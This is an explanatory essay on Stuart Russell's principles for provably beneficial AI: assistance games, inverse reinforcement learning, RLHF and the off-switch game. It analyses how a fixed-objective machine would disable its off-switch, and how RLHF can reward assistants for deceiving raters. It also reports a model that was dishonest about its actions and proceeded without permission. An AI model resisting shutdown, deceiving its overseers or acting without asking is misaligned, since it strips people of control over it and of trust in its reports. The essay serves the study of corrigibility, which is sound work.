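# Stuart Russell's three principles for provably beneficial machines

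## What the three principles say and why Russell proposed them

Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author, with Peter Norvig, of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, one of the field's main textbooks. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argued that AI researchers have been designing machines the wrong way, and he proposed three principles for designing them differently. A machine built on these principles would pursue what people want, start out unsure what that is, and learn it from what people do. Russell thinks such machines could stay under human control however capable they became, and that researchers could prove this mathematically.

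### The standard model and King Midas

Russell calls the existing approach the "standard model", in which people define an objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) traces the idea to Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means and take the end as given. For example, a route planner minimizes a quantity such as travel time, and a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, maximizes a sum of rewards. In both cases the objective comes from outside the machine, which treats it as fixed.

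The standard model rests on a theory of rational choice. Utility is a number expressing how good an outcome is for a person, and expected utility is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a traveller values catching a flight at 100 and missing it at 0. A bus gives a 70 per cent chance of catching it, so its expected utility is 70. A taxi gives a 95 per cent chance, but paying the fare lowers the traveller's utility by 15, which leaves 80, so the traveller should take the taxi. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions can be treated as maximizing expected utility. One condition is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

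A machine with a fixed objective gives no weight to anything the objective omits. If a self-driving taxi could raise the chance of catching the flight to 97 per cent by racing past a school, its score would go up from 80 to 82, and it would race. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king in Greek legend who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then watched his food, drink and family turn too. Walsh (2026), in *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, applies the name to badly thought-out prompts. Russell thinks a longer list of goals would not help much. He argued in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) that nobody can list and correctly weight every goal, exception and caveat, or even know what the right ones are. Such omissions hardly matter in chess, because the machine can't affect anything beyond the board.

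Russell's example from systems already in use is the software that selects social media posts. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that an algorithm rewarded for clicks will learn to cater to its users and also to change them so that their clicks become more predictable. The mechanism is plausible, but the support he cites is a magazine article he co-wrote, and he says only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization.

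A fixed objective also gives a machine a reason to keep people away from its off-switch. Suppose a robot's only objective is to deliver a cup of coffee, worth 1 if it arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch the robot off on the way. Its expected utility is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables it, so it would disable the switch even without a survival instinct. In his January 2017 slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell made the point in a line he has often repeated, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The argument applies only to a machine capable enough to foresee the interruption and prevent it, so Russell treats it as a problem that grows as AI advances.

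### How the wording changed

Russell had the idea in 2014, on the Paris Metro on his way to a choir rehearsal. According to *AI and Uncertainty*, he was listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* when it occurred to him that designers should build AI to support human experiences like that one. By January 2017 he had "three simple ideas" on a slide, and that spring he presented them in a TED talk. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell at TED 2017* (2017) announced the talk as a vision of "robots with uncertainty". The book later changed the slide's "robot" to "machine", "values" to "preferences" and "best" to "ultimate".

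| Slides, January 2017 | *Human Compatible*, 2019 |
|---|---|
| "The robot's only objective is to maximize the realization of human values" | "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences" |
| "The robot is initially uncertain about what those values are" | "The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are" |
| "The best source of information about human values is human behavior" | "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior" |

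Russell stopped using "values" because readers thought he meant morality. He was using the word as economists do, to mean roughly utility, which applies to anything "from pizza to paradise", as he writes in a passage of the book that Gardels reprints in *Human-Compatible AI*. The change from "best" to "ultimate" makes a stronger claim, that everything a machine learns about preferences comes in the end from something people did. A "best" source would leave room for others, such as a theory of the good that designers write down in advance.

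Russell's three principles are guidance for the people who design machines. He wants engineers to build machines whose decision-making has the structure the principles describe, not to type the principles into a computer. Isaac Asimov's three laws, by contrast, were built into his fictional robots as rules to obey.

### Human preferences as the only objective

A machine that met the first principle would be wholly altruistic. Russell contrasts it with an employee, who needs incentives because they have their own interests. The machine would have no interests of its own and would keep itself in working order only to benefit people, so Asimov's separate law of self-preservation would be unnecessary.

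Russell uses "preferences" broadly to mean how a person ranks complete possible futures, including gambles over them. Preferences in this sense include concern for other people and for one's own independence, and Russell uses this to answer the worry that helpful machines would leave people helpless. He argues that people mostly don't want to lose their abilities, so a machine serving their preferences would sometimes decline to help, as a parent eventually stops tying a child's shoelaces. He is less confident that designers would stick to this, since exertion is tiring and a slightly more helpful machine will always be tempting.

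Making preferences the target has drawn much criticism. The most familiar objection is that people disagree. In the book, Russell reports that one critic asked what entitles well-off Western scientists to settle the machine's values. He answers that he proposes to put in no values at all. Machines would learn to predict which life each person would prefer, using billions of separate models if necessary.

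That answers the charge that Russell wants to install his own morality, but it doesn't settle what a machine should do when one action affects two people who want different things. He gave Gardels the example of a simple utilitarian machine that adds up everyone's utilities. If an action affected only people in China, or only Americans, the machine would follow the preferences of the people affected. If it affected both groups, someone would have to make a trade-off, whether a machine or the United Nations.

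Adding up different people's preferences requires a common unit, and their choices don't supply one. If Ann rates a warm flat 1 and a cool one 0, while Ben rates warm 0 and cool 2, the total favours cool by 2 to 1. Tripling Ann's numbers wouldn't change any of her choices, even between gambles, but the total would then favour warm by 3 to 2. Russell lists how to make such comparisons between people among the open problems, along with what to do about people who wish others harm.

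In the February 2019 version of his slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell cites a result of the economist John Harsanyi. If people share the same beliefs about the future, any policy that can't be changed to make one person better off without making another worse off maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. Andrew Critch, Russell and Nishant Desai extended this in 2018 to people whose beliefs differ, and found that the weights must shift towards those whose predictions come true. If Ann gave rain a probability of 0.8 and Ben gave it 0.2, and they began with equal weights, then after a wet day Ann's preferences count four times as much as Ben's. Neither result determines the starting weights. Russell also suggests in the slides giving no weight to sadism and envy. That is sensible, but designers would have to make this moral judgement beforehand, which is hard to reconcile with the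 promise to put in no values.

Preferences also change. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept that a machine could cope with some changes. If a person changes their mind because they learned something, the machine can aim at what they would want once informed. The hard cases arise when later preferences are no better informed than earlier ones, as when people lower their hopes to fit an oppressive situation or become addicted. A machine that aims to satisfy preferences might even cause such changes, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others.

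Russell raises the same problem himself, asking whether a machine should serve the person of 2022, the person of 2035, or some average of the two. He compares a machine that shaped its user's wishes to propaganda, which has long taught people to want what suits the powerful. He offers no solution, though his definition of preferences helps, since a ranking of complete futures can put "being manipulated into contentment" near the bottom. But a machine that held people to their present rankings would block growth as well as manipulation, and Russell points out that infants have hardly any of the preferences they will hold as adults.

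A deeper criticism is that what people prefer may not be what is good, or may not form a ranking at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences case by case, from reasons and from richer ideas such as honesty or health. Sometimes those reasons don't settle the choice. Someone choosing between a democracy where they risk poverty and a secure life without political freedom may neither prefer one option nor consider them equal. No utility function can represent that gap, and the paper cites experiments in which people show such gaps. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, adds David Hume's point that facts about what people choose cannot establish what they ought to choose. The same recorded choice of A over B could reflect a deep commitment or a misreading of the options. Spizzirri calls Russell's approach a real improvement on earlier ones, but objects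 that it allows for uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether they have one.

Russell replies in the book that his aim is more modest than his critics suppose. He argues that moral dilemmas have good arguments on both sides and that machines could get most of them wrong without catastrophe. He does not consider the survival of the human race such a dilemma. He also accepts limits on what a preference can justify. He told Gardels that one person's right to live outweighs another's religious reason for killing them.

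This reply seems right about catastrophes. A person who cannot rank freedom against security can still rank both above extinction. It gives less support to the mathematics, because the theorems Russell wants assume a utility function for each person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score works well enough in narrow settings such as buying groceries or planning a trip. For a general assistant, they would replace preferences with standards that fit its role, negotiated among everyone with a stake. People would still disagree when negotiating these standards, but those who differ about almost everything can often agree on what a doctor or an assistant may do.

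### Uncertainty as a reason to ask

Russell has described the second principle as less a principle than a statement of fact, since people's preferences are in people and a machine cannot start out knowing them. To see how this affects a machine's behaviour, suppose it recommends one of two treatments to a patient. A patient who puts length of life first values the aggressive treatment at 10 and the gentle one at 4. A patient who puts comfort first values them at 0 and 8. The machine starts with a prior probability of one half for each type of patient. The aggressive treatment then has an expected utility of 5 and the gentle one 6, so the machine would recommend the gentle one.

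Then the machine learns that this patient once accepted a painful drug in the hope of living longer. Eighty per cent of life-first patients would do that, compared with 20 per cent of comfort-first patients. The machine's revised probabilities, its posterior, are 0.8 for life-first and 0.2 for comfort-first. The gentle treatment scores 4.8 and the aggressive one 8, so the machine now recommends the aggressive one instead.

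Better still, the machine could have asked the patient at the start. If the patient answers truthfully, the outcome is worth 10 half the time and 8 the other half, an average of 9, compared with 6 if the machine acts on its prior. Asking therefore adds 3 on average, so the machine has reason to ask whenever the drawbacks of asking amount to less than that.

A machine with a fixed objective could have made the same first recommendation. If it were given the averages for the two types of patient, 5 and 6, as settled values, it would also pick the gentle treatment. Russell concedes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that uncertainty that can never be resolved is equivalent to an ordinary fixed objective, because it can be averaged out in advance. Uncertainty makes a difference only while more evidence can arrive. The case for the second principle therefore depends on the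 machine continuing to get information from people.

Russell returns to the coffee example to argue that a machine this unsure of what people want can still be useful. A request for coffee is evidence that the person values coffee more than the machine had supposed, other things being equal. If the machine fetches the coffee and leaves everything else as it was, its ignorance of the person's preferences about the rest of the house does little harm.

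In October 2026 Russell returned to the subject in an interview with the technology news site The Information. OpenAI had just cancelled the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had got worse in two respects: it was not always honest about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*). "I think it's about time," Russell said of the decision in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. The Ukrainian site InternetUA, in *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), reports that he called perfect alignment, meaning machines that know exactly what people want and help them get it, an unattainable goal. He said he had first used the term in 2014 and now regretted it. "Value alignment" is a heading in his 2017 slides.

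This is less of a retreat than it sounds. Russell was rejecting the idea that engineers can finish alignment before they leave the machine to run, and his second principle had already rejected it. The Astra episode fits his diagnosis, since he would expect a machine that treats its objective as settled to fail to ask permission. It is weak evidence for his remedy, because nobody had shown that Astra would ask if it were built on his principles. In the same interview he called for mandatory government certification of models before release, as with passenger aircraft.

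### Behaviour as the source

Russell defines "behaviour" broadly in the third principle, which would be implausible if the word meant only purchases and clicks. He includes choices, inaction, commands, requests, guidance and permissions, as well as the artifacts and social structures that people have made. Books therefore count, and so does the state of a room. People have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so the way a shelf is arranged is evidence about what its owner wants, which gives a machine some reason to leave it as it is.

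The machine uses people's behaviour as evidence about their preferences and doesn't have to copy it. For example, it can learn about a burglar's preferences from a burglary without imitating the burglar. Inverse reinforcement learning, the technique of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, formalises this idea, and it has to allow for people who act against their own preferences.

### What "provably beneficial" means

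Russell calls machines built this way "provably beneficial", though the guarantee is weaker than the phrase suggests. The method, set out in his 2017 slides, is to define a formal problem, assume that the machine solves it arbitrarily well, prove that a person is better off with the machine than without it, and then gradually make the problem more realistic. The proof applies to the formal problem, and no theorem can establish whether a real machine in a real setting matches that problem's assumptions.

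The formal problem Russell settled on is the assistance game, in which a person and a machine share the person's reward function but only the person knows it. In 2022 Russell reported that a machine solving such a game has "nonnegative value to humans", under certain assumptions about its prior. This is weaker than saying that people will be better off, since it includes machines that make no difference. One of the assumptions concerns which reward functions the prior treats as possible. If the prior gives the person's true preferences a probability of zero, no amount of evidence will raise it. In the book Russell therefore asks that the machine give some probability, however small, to every preference that is logically possible.

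## How a machine can learn what a person wants while helping

The technique behind Russell's third principle is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from behaviour. A reward function is a rule that scores states and actions, and ordinary reinforcement learning uses it to find behaviour that scores highly. Russell proposed the IRL problem in 1998 and published algorithms for it with Andrew Ng in 2000.

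Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, and people also make mistakes. A common version of IRL therefore assumes that people pick better options more often, but not always, with the probability of an action proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. Suppose a coffee drinker values coffee at 2 and tea at 0, while a tea drinker has the reverse values. The coffee drinker picks coffee with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88. A machine that starts with even odds on the two types would give "coffee drinker" a probability of 0.88 after seeing one cup of coffee and 0.98 after two. If the second cup were tea, the machine would go back to even odds.

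The simplest way to use IRL would be to let a machine watch a person, infer their reward function and adopt it as its own. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, points out two flaws in this plan. One is that a machine that watched somebody drink coffee every morning would end up wanting coffee itself. Russell's first principle avoids this, since a machine that works for the person's preferences would bring them a cup instead.

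The other flaw is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person acts efficiently, as if nobody were watching, but efficient behaviour is a poor way to teach. Someone who makes coffee as fast as possible never shows the machine where the spare beans are, or what to do if the pot is left on the heat. A good teacher would stop to explain these things and let the learner try, and the learner would ask questions, but the assumption of efficiency rules this out.

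### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore proposed the assistance game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The game has a set of possible world states, a set of actions for the person and another for the machine, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. A parameter, θ (theta), represents the person's preferences and determines the reward function.

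At the start, θ and the first state are drawn from a prior that both players know. Only the person sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state, choose actions and see each other's actions. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. The machine's choices can depend on the states and actions it has seen, but not on the rewards, because the rewards would reveal θ.

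Russell's three principles correspond to parts of this game. The shared reward makes the person's preferences the machine's only objective, the hidden θ makes the machine uncertain about those preferences, and the person's actions are its evidence about them. An earlier model by Alan Fern and colleagues also had a machine helping with a hidden goal, but it treated the person as part of the environment. In this game the person is a player, which gives them a reason to teach the machine what they want.

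The definition assumes that the person knows θ and that θ never changes. Both assumptions are doubtful, and later work relaxes them. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who has to find out what they like by trying things. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed θ with a list of possible goals in ordinary language, which the machine revises during the conversation.

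### Paperclips and staples

To illustrate the value of teaching, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a game in which a robot helps a person make office supplies. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1.

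The robot gets no further information after the person's move, so its best action is the one that would be right if θ equalled its average estimate. Suppose it starts by treating every value of θ as equally likely and assumes that the person will make whatever is worth most. If the person makes two staples, the robot concludes that θ lies between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. It then makes 90 staples, which it expects to be worth 67.5, compared with 50 for the mixed batch.

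That is a mistake if θ is 0.49, because the person barely prefers staples and would be much happier with 50 of each. The person can get this result by making one of each, since the robot will then conclude that θ is 0.5.

| Person makes | Worth | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The person gives up 0.02 on their own move and gains 4.1 on the robot's. For any θ below 0.5, this is worthwhile if making one of each gives a higher total than making two staples. Making one of each gives 1 + 50 = 51, and making two staples gives 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ). The totals are equal at the lower limit, θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the upper limit is 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these limits the person should make one of each, whereas an expert who ignored the robot would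 do so only at exactly 0.5.

The robot can still interpret the person's choices in the same way once the person follows this rule. One of each now means that θ is between 0.446 and 0.554, and the average is still 0.5, so the robot should still make 50 of each. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The example proves that expert behaviour is not always the best way to teach, even when the learner expects an expert. The gain from teaching is small in this example. Averaged over all values of θ, the total rises only from 69 to about 69.27, because the two strategies differ only when θ is near the middle.

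### Why the machine only needs to track its belief

Cooperative games in which both players hold private information are extremely hard to solve, since each player has to consider everything the other might have seen. In an assistance game the only private information is θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to prove that the game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for a single decision-maker who can't see the whole state.

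The reduction uses an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator tells the machine what to do and gives the person a list of instructions, one for each possible θ. The person follows the instruction for their own θ, and the coordinator uses what they did to update the probability of each θ. With 100 world states and 20 possible θs, the coordinator's problem has 2,000 hidden states, however long the game has been running.

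The machine therefore needs to track only the current state and its belief, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the possible values of θ. If ten vague hints and one clear answer lead to the same probabilities, the machine should act the same way after either.

The reduced problem can still be very large. If the person has three actions and θ has 20 possible values, the coordinator has about 3.5 billion lists to choose from at every step. The proof also describes the best two players could do if they agreed on a strategy beforehand, and the paper concedes that nobody can program a real person to follow one.

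Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulation in which programs played both parts. In the first half, the "person" steered a robot around a grid where some areas were worth more than others. In the second half, the robot started from a random square and acted alone, using what it had learned through IRL. The expert demonstration went straight to the best square and stayed there, while the instructive one in the paper's illustration visited both valuable areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features, the robot lost less reward after instructive demonstrations than after expert ones. It also learned best when it assumed the person was good but imperfect. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing, and one that expects perfection can't distinguish between reward functions with the same best path. The simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot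 would interpret its moves, an advantage human teachers lack.

### From toy problems to Minecraft

For years, researchers solved only assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell also co-wrote, introduced one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In it, a person builds a house from a blueprint in the game Minecraft, and an assistant that can't see the blueprint tries to help. Both players gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose a point for each block incorrectly placed or removed.

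A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, failed at this. Early in training almost every block the assistant placed was wrong, so it learned to do nearly nothing. The researchers then tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which helped slightly. They warned that this change meant the setup was no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from building.

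AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from choosing how to act. A neural network predicts the blueprint and the person's next actions, and a search procedure adapted from the Go and chess program AlphaZero uses these predictions to plan. Working with a simulated person, the assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant fine-tuned to imitate a human expert built only 3 per cent.

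The quality of the assistant depended heavily on how the person was simulated. Laidlaw and colleagues tried models of the person that act nearly optimally, but these predicted real players badly and produced the worst assistants. The best model combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people.

After a practice round, 16 participants each built the same house alone and with three assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Participants were impressed that it learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others like them.

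This is good evidence that assistance games can be solved at a useful size. It is weaker evidence that they beat other methods, because the imitation-trained assistant had only about nine sessions of expert help to copy. Training is also easier in Minecraft because the training program has every blueprint and can score each block correctly, while nobody has a comparable record of what real users want.

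Two papers from July 2026 cover the mathematics of solving these games. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-wrote, studies a person and an assistant who play many short rounds. The person's preference can change from round to round. With 10 possible preferences and 10 actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ pairs of strategies, too many to check one by one. The paper gives the first efficient learning algorithms with a guarantee. Over time, the players earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned.

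The total shortfall below that 63 per cent mark grows roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds, so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the players agree on a code in advance, the total grows roughly as T^(1/2). Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall per round is 0.1 without a code and 0.01 with one. No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63 per cent unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

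These guarantees rest on strong assumptions. The assistant sees the reward after every round, which the original game doesn't allow, and the person must also follow a learning algorithm. The person's preferences can change, but only in a sequence fixed before play begins. The paper proves that learning is fundamentally limited when preferences respond to earlier rounds, which is a serious restriction if assistants can influence what people want.

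Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, looked for games that are easy to solve exactly. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the robot gives A a probability of 0.2 and the person puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted A would always make that move, and someone who wanted B would make it half the time, so IRL raises the probability of A only to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or one third. The robot then puts its block on top and builds B. If the person had put a block on top instead, that would also have ruled out A, so a person who wants A cannot get it whenever the robot's prior for A is below one third.

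A robot that expects to be taught does better. It reasons that a person who wanted B would have put the block on top, since that loses them nothing and makes their goal clear, so a block at the side must mean A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution whenever every goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't lower the payoff. The paperclip game doesn't meet the second condition, because the signal there lowers the payoff by 0.02.

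The weakness of this approach is that people may not be teaching. Suppose one person in five wants A. The IRL robot then builds the right shape only for the 80 per cent of people who want B. The robot that expects teaching builds the right shape for everyone who teaches. But if people ignore the robot, half of those who want B put their block at the side and get A, so the second robot's success rate falls to 60 per cent. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot at least responds to what people do, which gives them more control over the result. That reply seems fair if people know the code, but less so if they don't.

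### How training on human feedback differs

Developers of chat assistants generally use another method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls it "a default ingredient in many LLM pipelines". People compare a model's answers, and engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model usually relies on the same formula as the coffee and tea example, so if one answer scores 2 points more than another, the prediction is that people will prefer it 88 per cent of the time.

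RLHF therefore learns from human choices, in line with Russell's third principle. But once the reward model is finished, the assistant trains against a fixed score, much as in the standard model. For example, in the RLHF stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recent open recipe for training a language model, an existing reward model supplied every reward. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) describes how a fixed reward model can also become less reliable during training, because the assistant starts producing answers unlike those the reward model learned from. Some developers replace the human judges with an AI, which is much cheaper, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that the AI judge's biases can then distort the objective.

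Laidlaw and colleagues make two further criticisms of RLHF. Raters can be fooled, so RLHF can reward an assistant for deceiving them. And because raters usually judge one reply at a time, an assistant has little reason to ask a question that would help only later. In an assistance game the reward depends on what the person really wants, so the assistant gains nothing by deceiving them. The Minecraft study didn't test these arguments about incentives against RLHF. The researchers left RLHF out because raters would struggle to judge single moves, such as a step to the left.

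Laidlaw and colleagues sketched how to train a language model in an assistance game. One model would play a user with a written task that the assistant can't see, and another would read the task and judge whether the assistant had completed it. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes a similar setup, in which a small assistant trained in conversations with simulated users. The assistant did best when the reward came from the simulated user rather than a separate judge. Doing without the judge saves computing power, but Laidlaw and colleagues wanted one so that the assistant wouldn't be rewarded for fooling the user.

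### Whether the framework fits deep learning

Rohin Shah, a former student of Russell's, doubts that assistance games, which he has worked on himself, can make advanced deep learning systems safe. He argues that deep learning searches through a vast number of possible programs for one that does well in training. If that program does the thinking, it has to be uncertain about what people want and learn from their behaviour. But many different programs behave identically on the training examples. Only some of them would reason like the machine in an assistance game, and designers don't know how to choose between them.

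Shah doesn't conclude that the framework is irrelevant. He thinks assistance games address what an AI system should do, but he considers the question of how to make it do that more pressing. Alex Turner thinks, with only moderate confidence, that assistance games are mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning, while defenders reply that deep learning can solve them as well as it can solve anything else. Shah also notes that today's chatbots look a lot like assistants, which counts as a successful prediction, but he doubts that work on assistance games contributed much to this.

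AssistanceZero supports the defenders' claim that deep learning can solve these games, but it doesn't remove Shah's worry. After training, Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search and had the network choose moves directly, and the assistant did just as well. Explicit planning over possible blueprints had shaped the network during training, but the finished assistant didn't need it. Good results alone can't show whether the network still takes different possible goals into account.

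Another approach is to keep the uncertainty outside the network, where people can inspect it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, an assistant built around an ordinary language model. REVOIR writes down several guesses about what the user wants, gives each a weight, and simulates how the user might answer a question. It then uses the same calculation as in the treatment example to decide whether to ask.

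On simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences when it had examples of other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could easily correct a mistake. Ordinary reasoning models didn't adapt like this, and generally asked fewer questions as they put more effort into reasoning. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in three models that handle images and text, which often failed to ask for clarification even when told to do so if uncertain.

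These results suggest that explicit uncertainty helps in a way that more reasoning alone does not. But all of REVOIR's users were simulated, and a language model still proposes the guesses and sets their weights. If those guesses never include what the user actually wants, REVOIR has the same problem as a machine whose prior rules out the true preferences.

REVOIR resembles what Russell expected AI in general to become. In 2022 he predicted that "in the coming decade" the field would move away from end-to-end deep learning, in which one network learns the whole task from data. He expected a return to systems built from separate parts with clear meanings, based on logic and probability, with deep learning mainly handling raw perception. One of his reasons was that deep learning systems often failed in unfamiliar situations. The shift hadn't happened by late 2026, though his decade runs until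 2032. Language models had improved enormously, and even REVOIR relies on one for far more than perception.

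## When a machine has reason to let itself be switched off

The coffee robot described earlier would disable its off-switch because nothing a person did could change its objective. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues worked out what changes if the robot works for a person but doesn't know exactly what that person wants. Russell, a co-author, calls the off-switch problem the core of the control problem. If people can switch a machine off, he argues, they may be able to control it in other ways too.

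Nate Soares and colleagues tried in 2015 to design a corrigible machine, one that lets people correct it or shut it down. They adjusted the machine's utility function, but at best this made it indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted a machine with a positive reason to leave the switch alone.

### Three moves

In the off-switch game, the machine is considering one action, which is worth U to the person. The person's choice depends on U, while the machine has only a prior over it. The machine moves first and can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the machine off. Both players receive the same payoff, as in any assistance game.

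| Machine's move | Person would allow the action | Person would switch the machine off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Acting at once covers anything that bypasses the person, including disabling the switch.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) takes up an example from Russell's *Human Compatible*, in which an assistant must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. The assistant treats every value from −40 to 60 as equally likely for what the booking is worth to her. Booking at once has an expected utility of 10, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant asks first, Alice has a 60 per cent chance of approving, and the hotel is then worth 30 to her on average. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. This is 8 more than booking at once because Alice would stop the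 bad bookings, which have a 40 per cent chance and an average loss of 20.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalizes this. They define the machine's incentive to wait, Δ, as the expected utility of waiting minus that of the better of its other two moves. A rational person allows the action when U is at least 0 and switches the machine off otherwise. With such a person, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad.

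The proof compares waiting with each alternative. Waiting gives the person U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, the better result in every case. In the hotel example, waiting avoids expected losses of 8 compared with acting at once, and keeps expected gains of 18 compared with switching off. Δ is the smaller of these two amounts. Decision theorists have long known that free information cannot make someone who maximizes expected utility worse off on average, and the person's veto is free information about whether U is positive.

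This works only if the person's answer depends on what they want. Suppose the assistant treated Alice's answer as random, with a 40 per cent chance of refusal regardless of the hotel's worth. Asking would then be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, less than booking at once, so the assistant would have no reason to let Alice switch it off.

The veto must also be the machine's only way to learn what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a machine with another source of information might disable its switch, consult that source and then decide. If Alice's old hotel reviews revealed whether she would like this hotel, the assistant could get the full 18 without asking her. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore lists the machine's access to information as a condition for deference, alongside well-calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational person.

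### People who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off-switch. The car has fairly good information about what it should do, and a toddler who presses the switch probably hasn't noticed a problem with the driving.

To model less extreme cases, they assume that people err more often when little is at stake. They also assume that the machine's belief about U follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². Theorem 2 then gives the incentive to wait:

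Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U to them, and π′(U) is how fast that probability rises as U rises. The average of π′(U), written E[π′(U)], measures how sensitive the person's choice is to U. C is a correction, in which the person overrules the machine's best guess. If μ is positive, the machine's best guess is to act, so a correction means switching the machine off.

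The second term, |μ| × Pr(C), is the average loss that corrections would cause if they came at random. The first term offsets this loss, because real corrections come more often when the machine is wrong, and it grows with the machine's uncertainty and the person's sensitivity.

The table below applies the formula to an action with a mean value of 10. For simplicity, the person's error in judging U is normally distributed, which the theorem also allows.

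| Spread of machine's belief (σ) | Spread of person's error | Variance × sensitivity | Mean × chance of correction | Incentive to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 11.32 | 3.69 | 7.63 |
| 30 | 40 | 7.04 | 4.21 | 2.83 |
| 9 | 40 | 0.77 | 4.04 | −3.27 |

When a person's judgement is poor, an uncertain machine still waits for their decision, but a confident one acts without asking, as the car does with the toddler.

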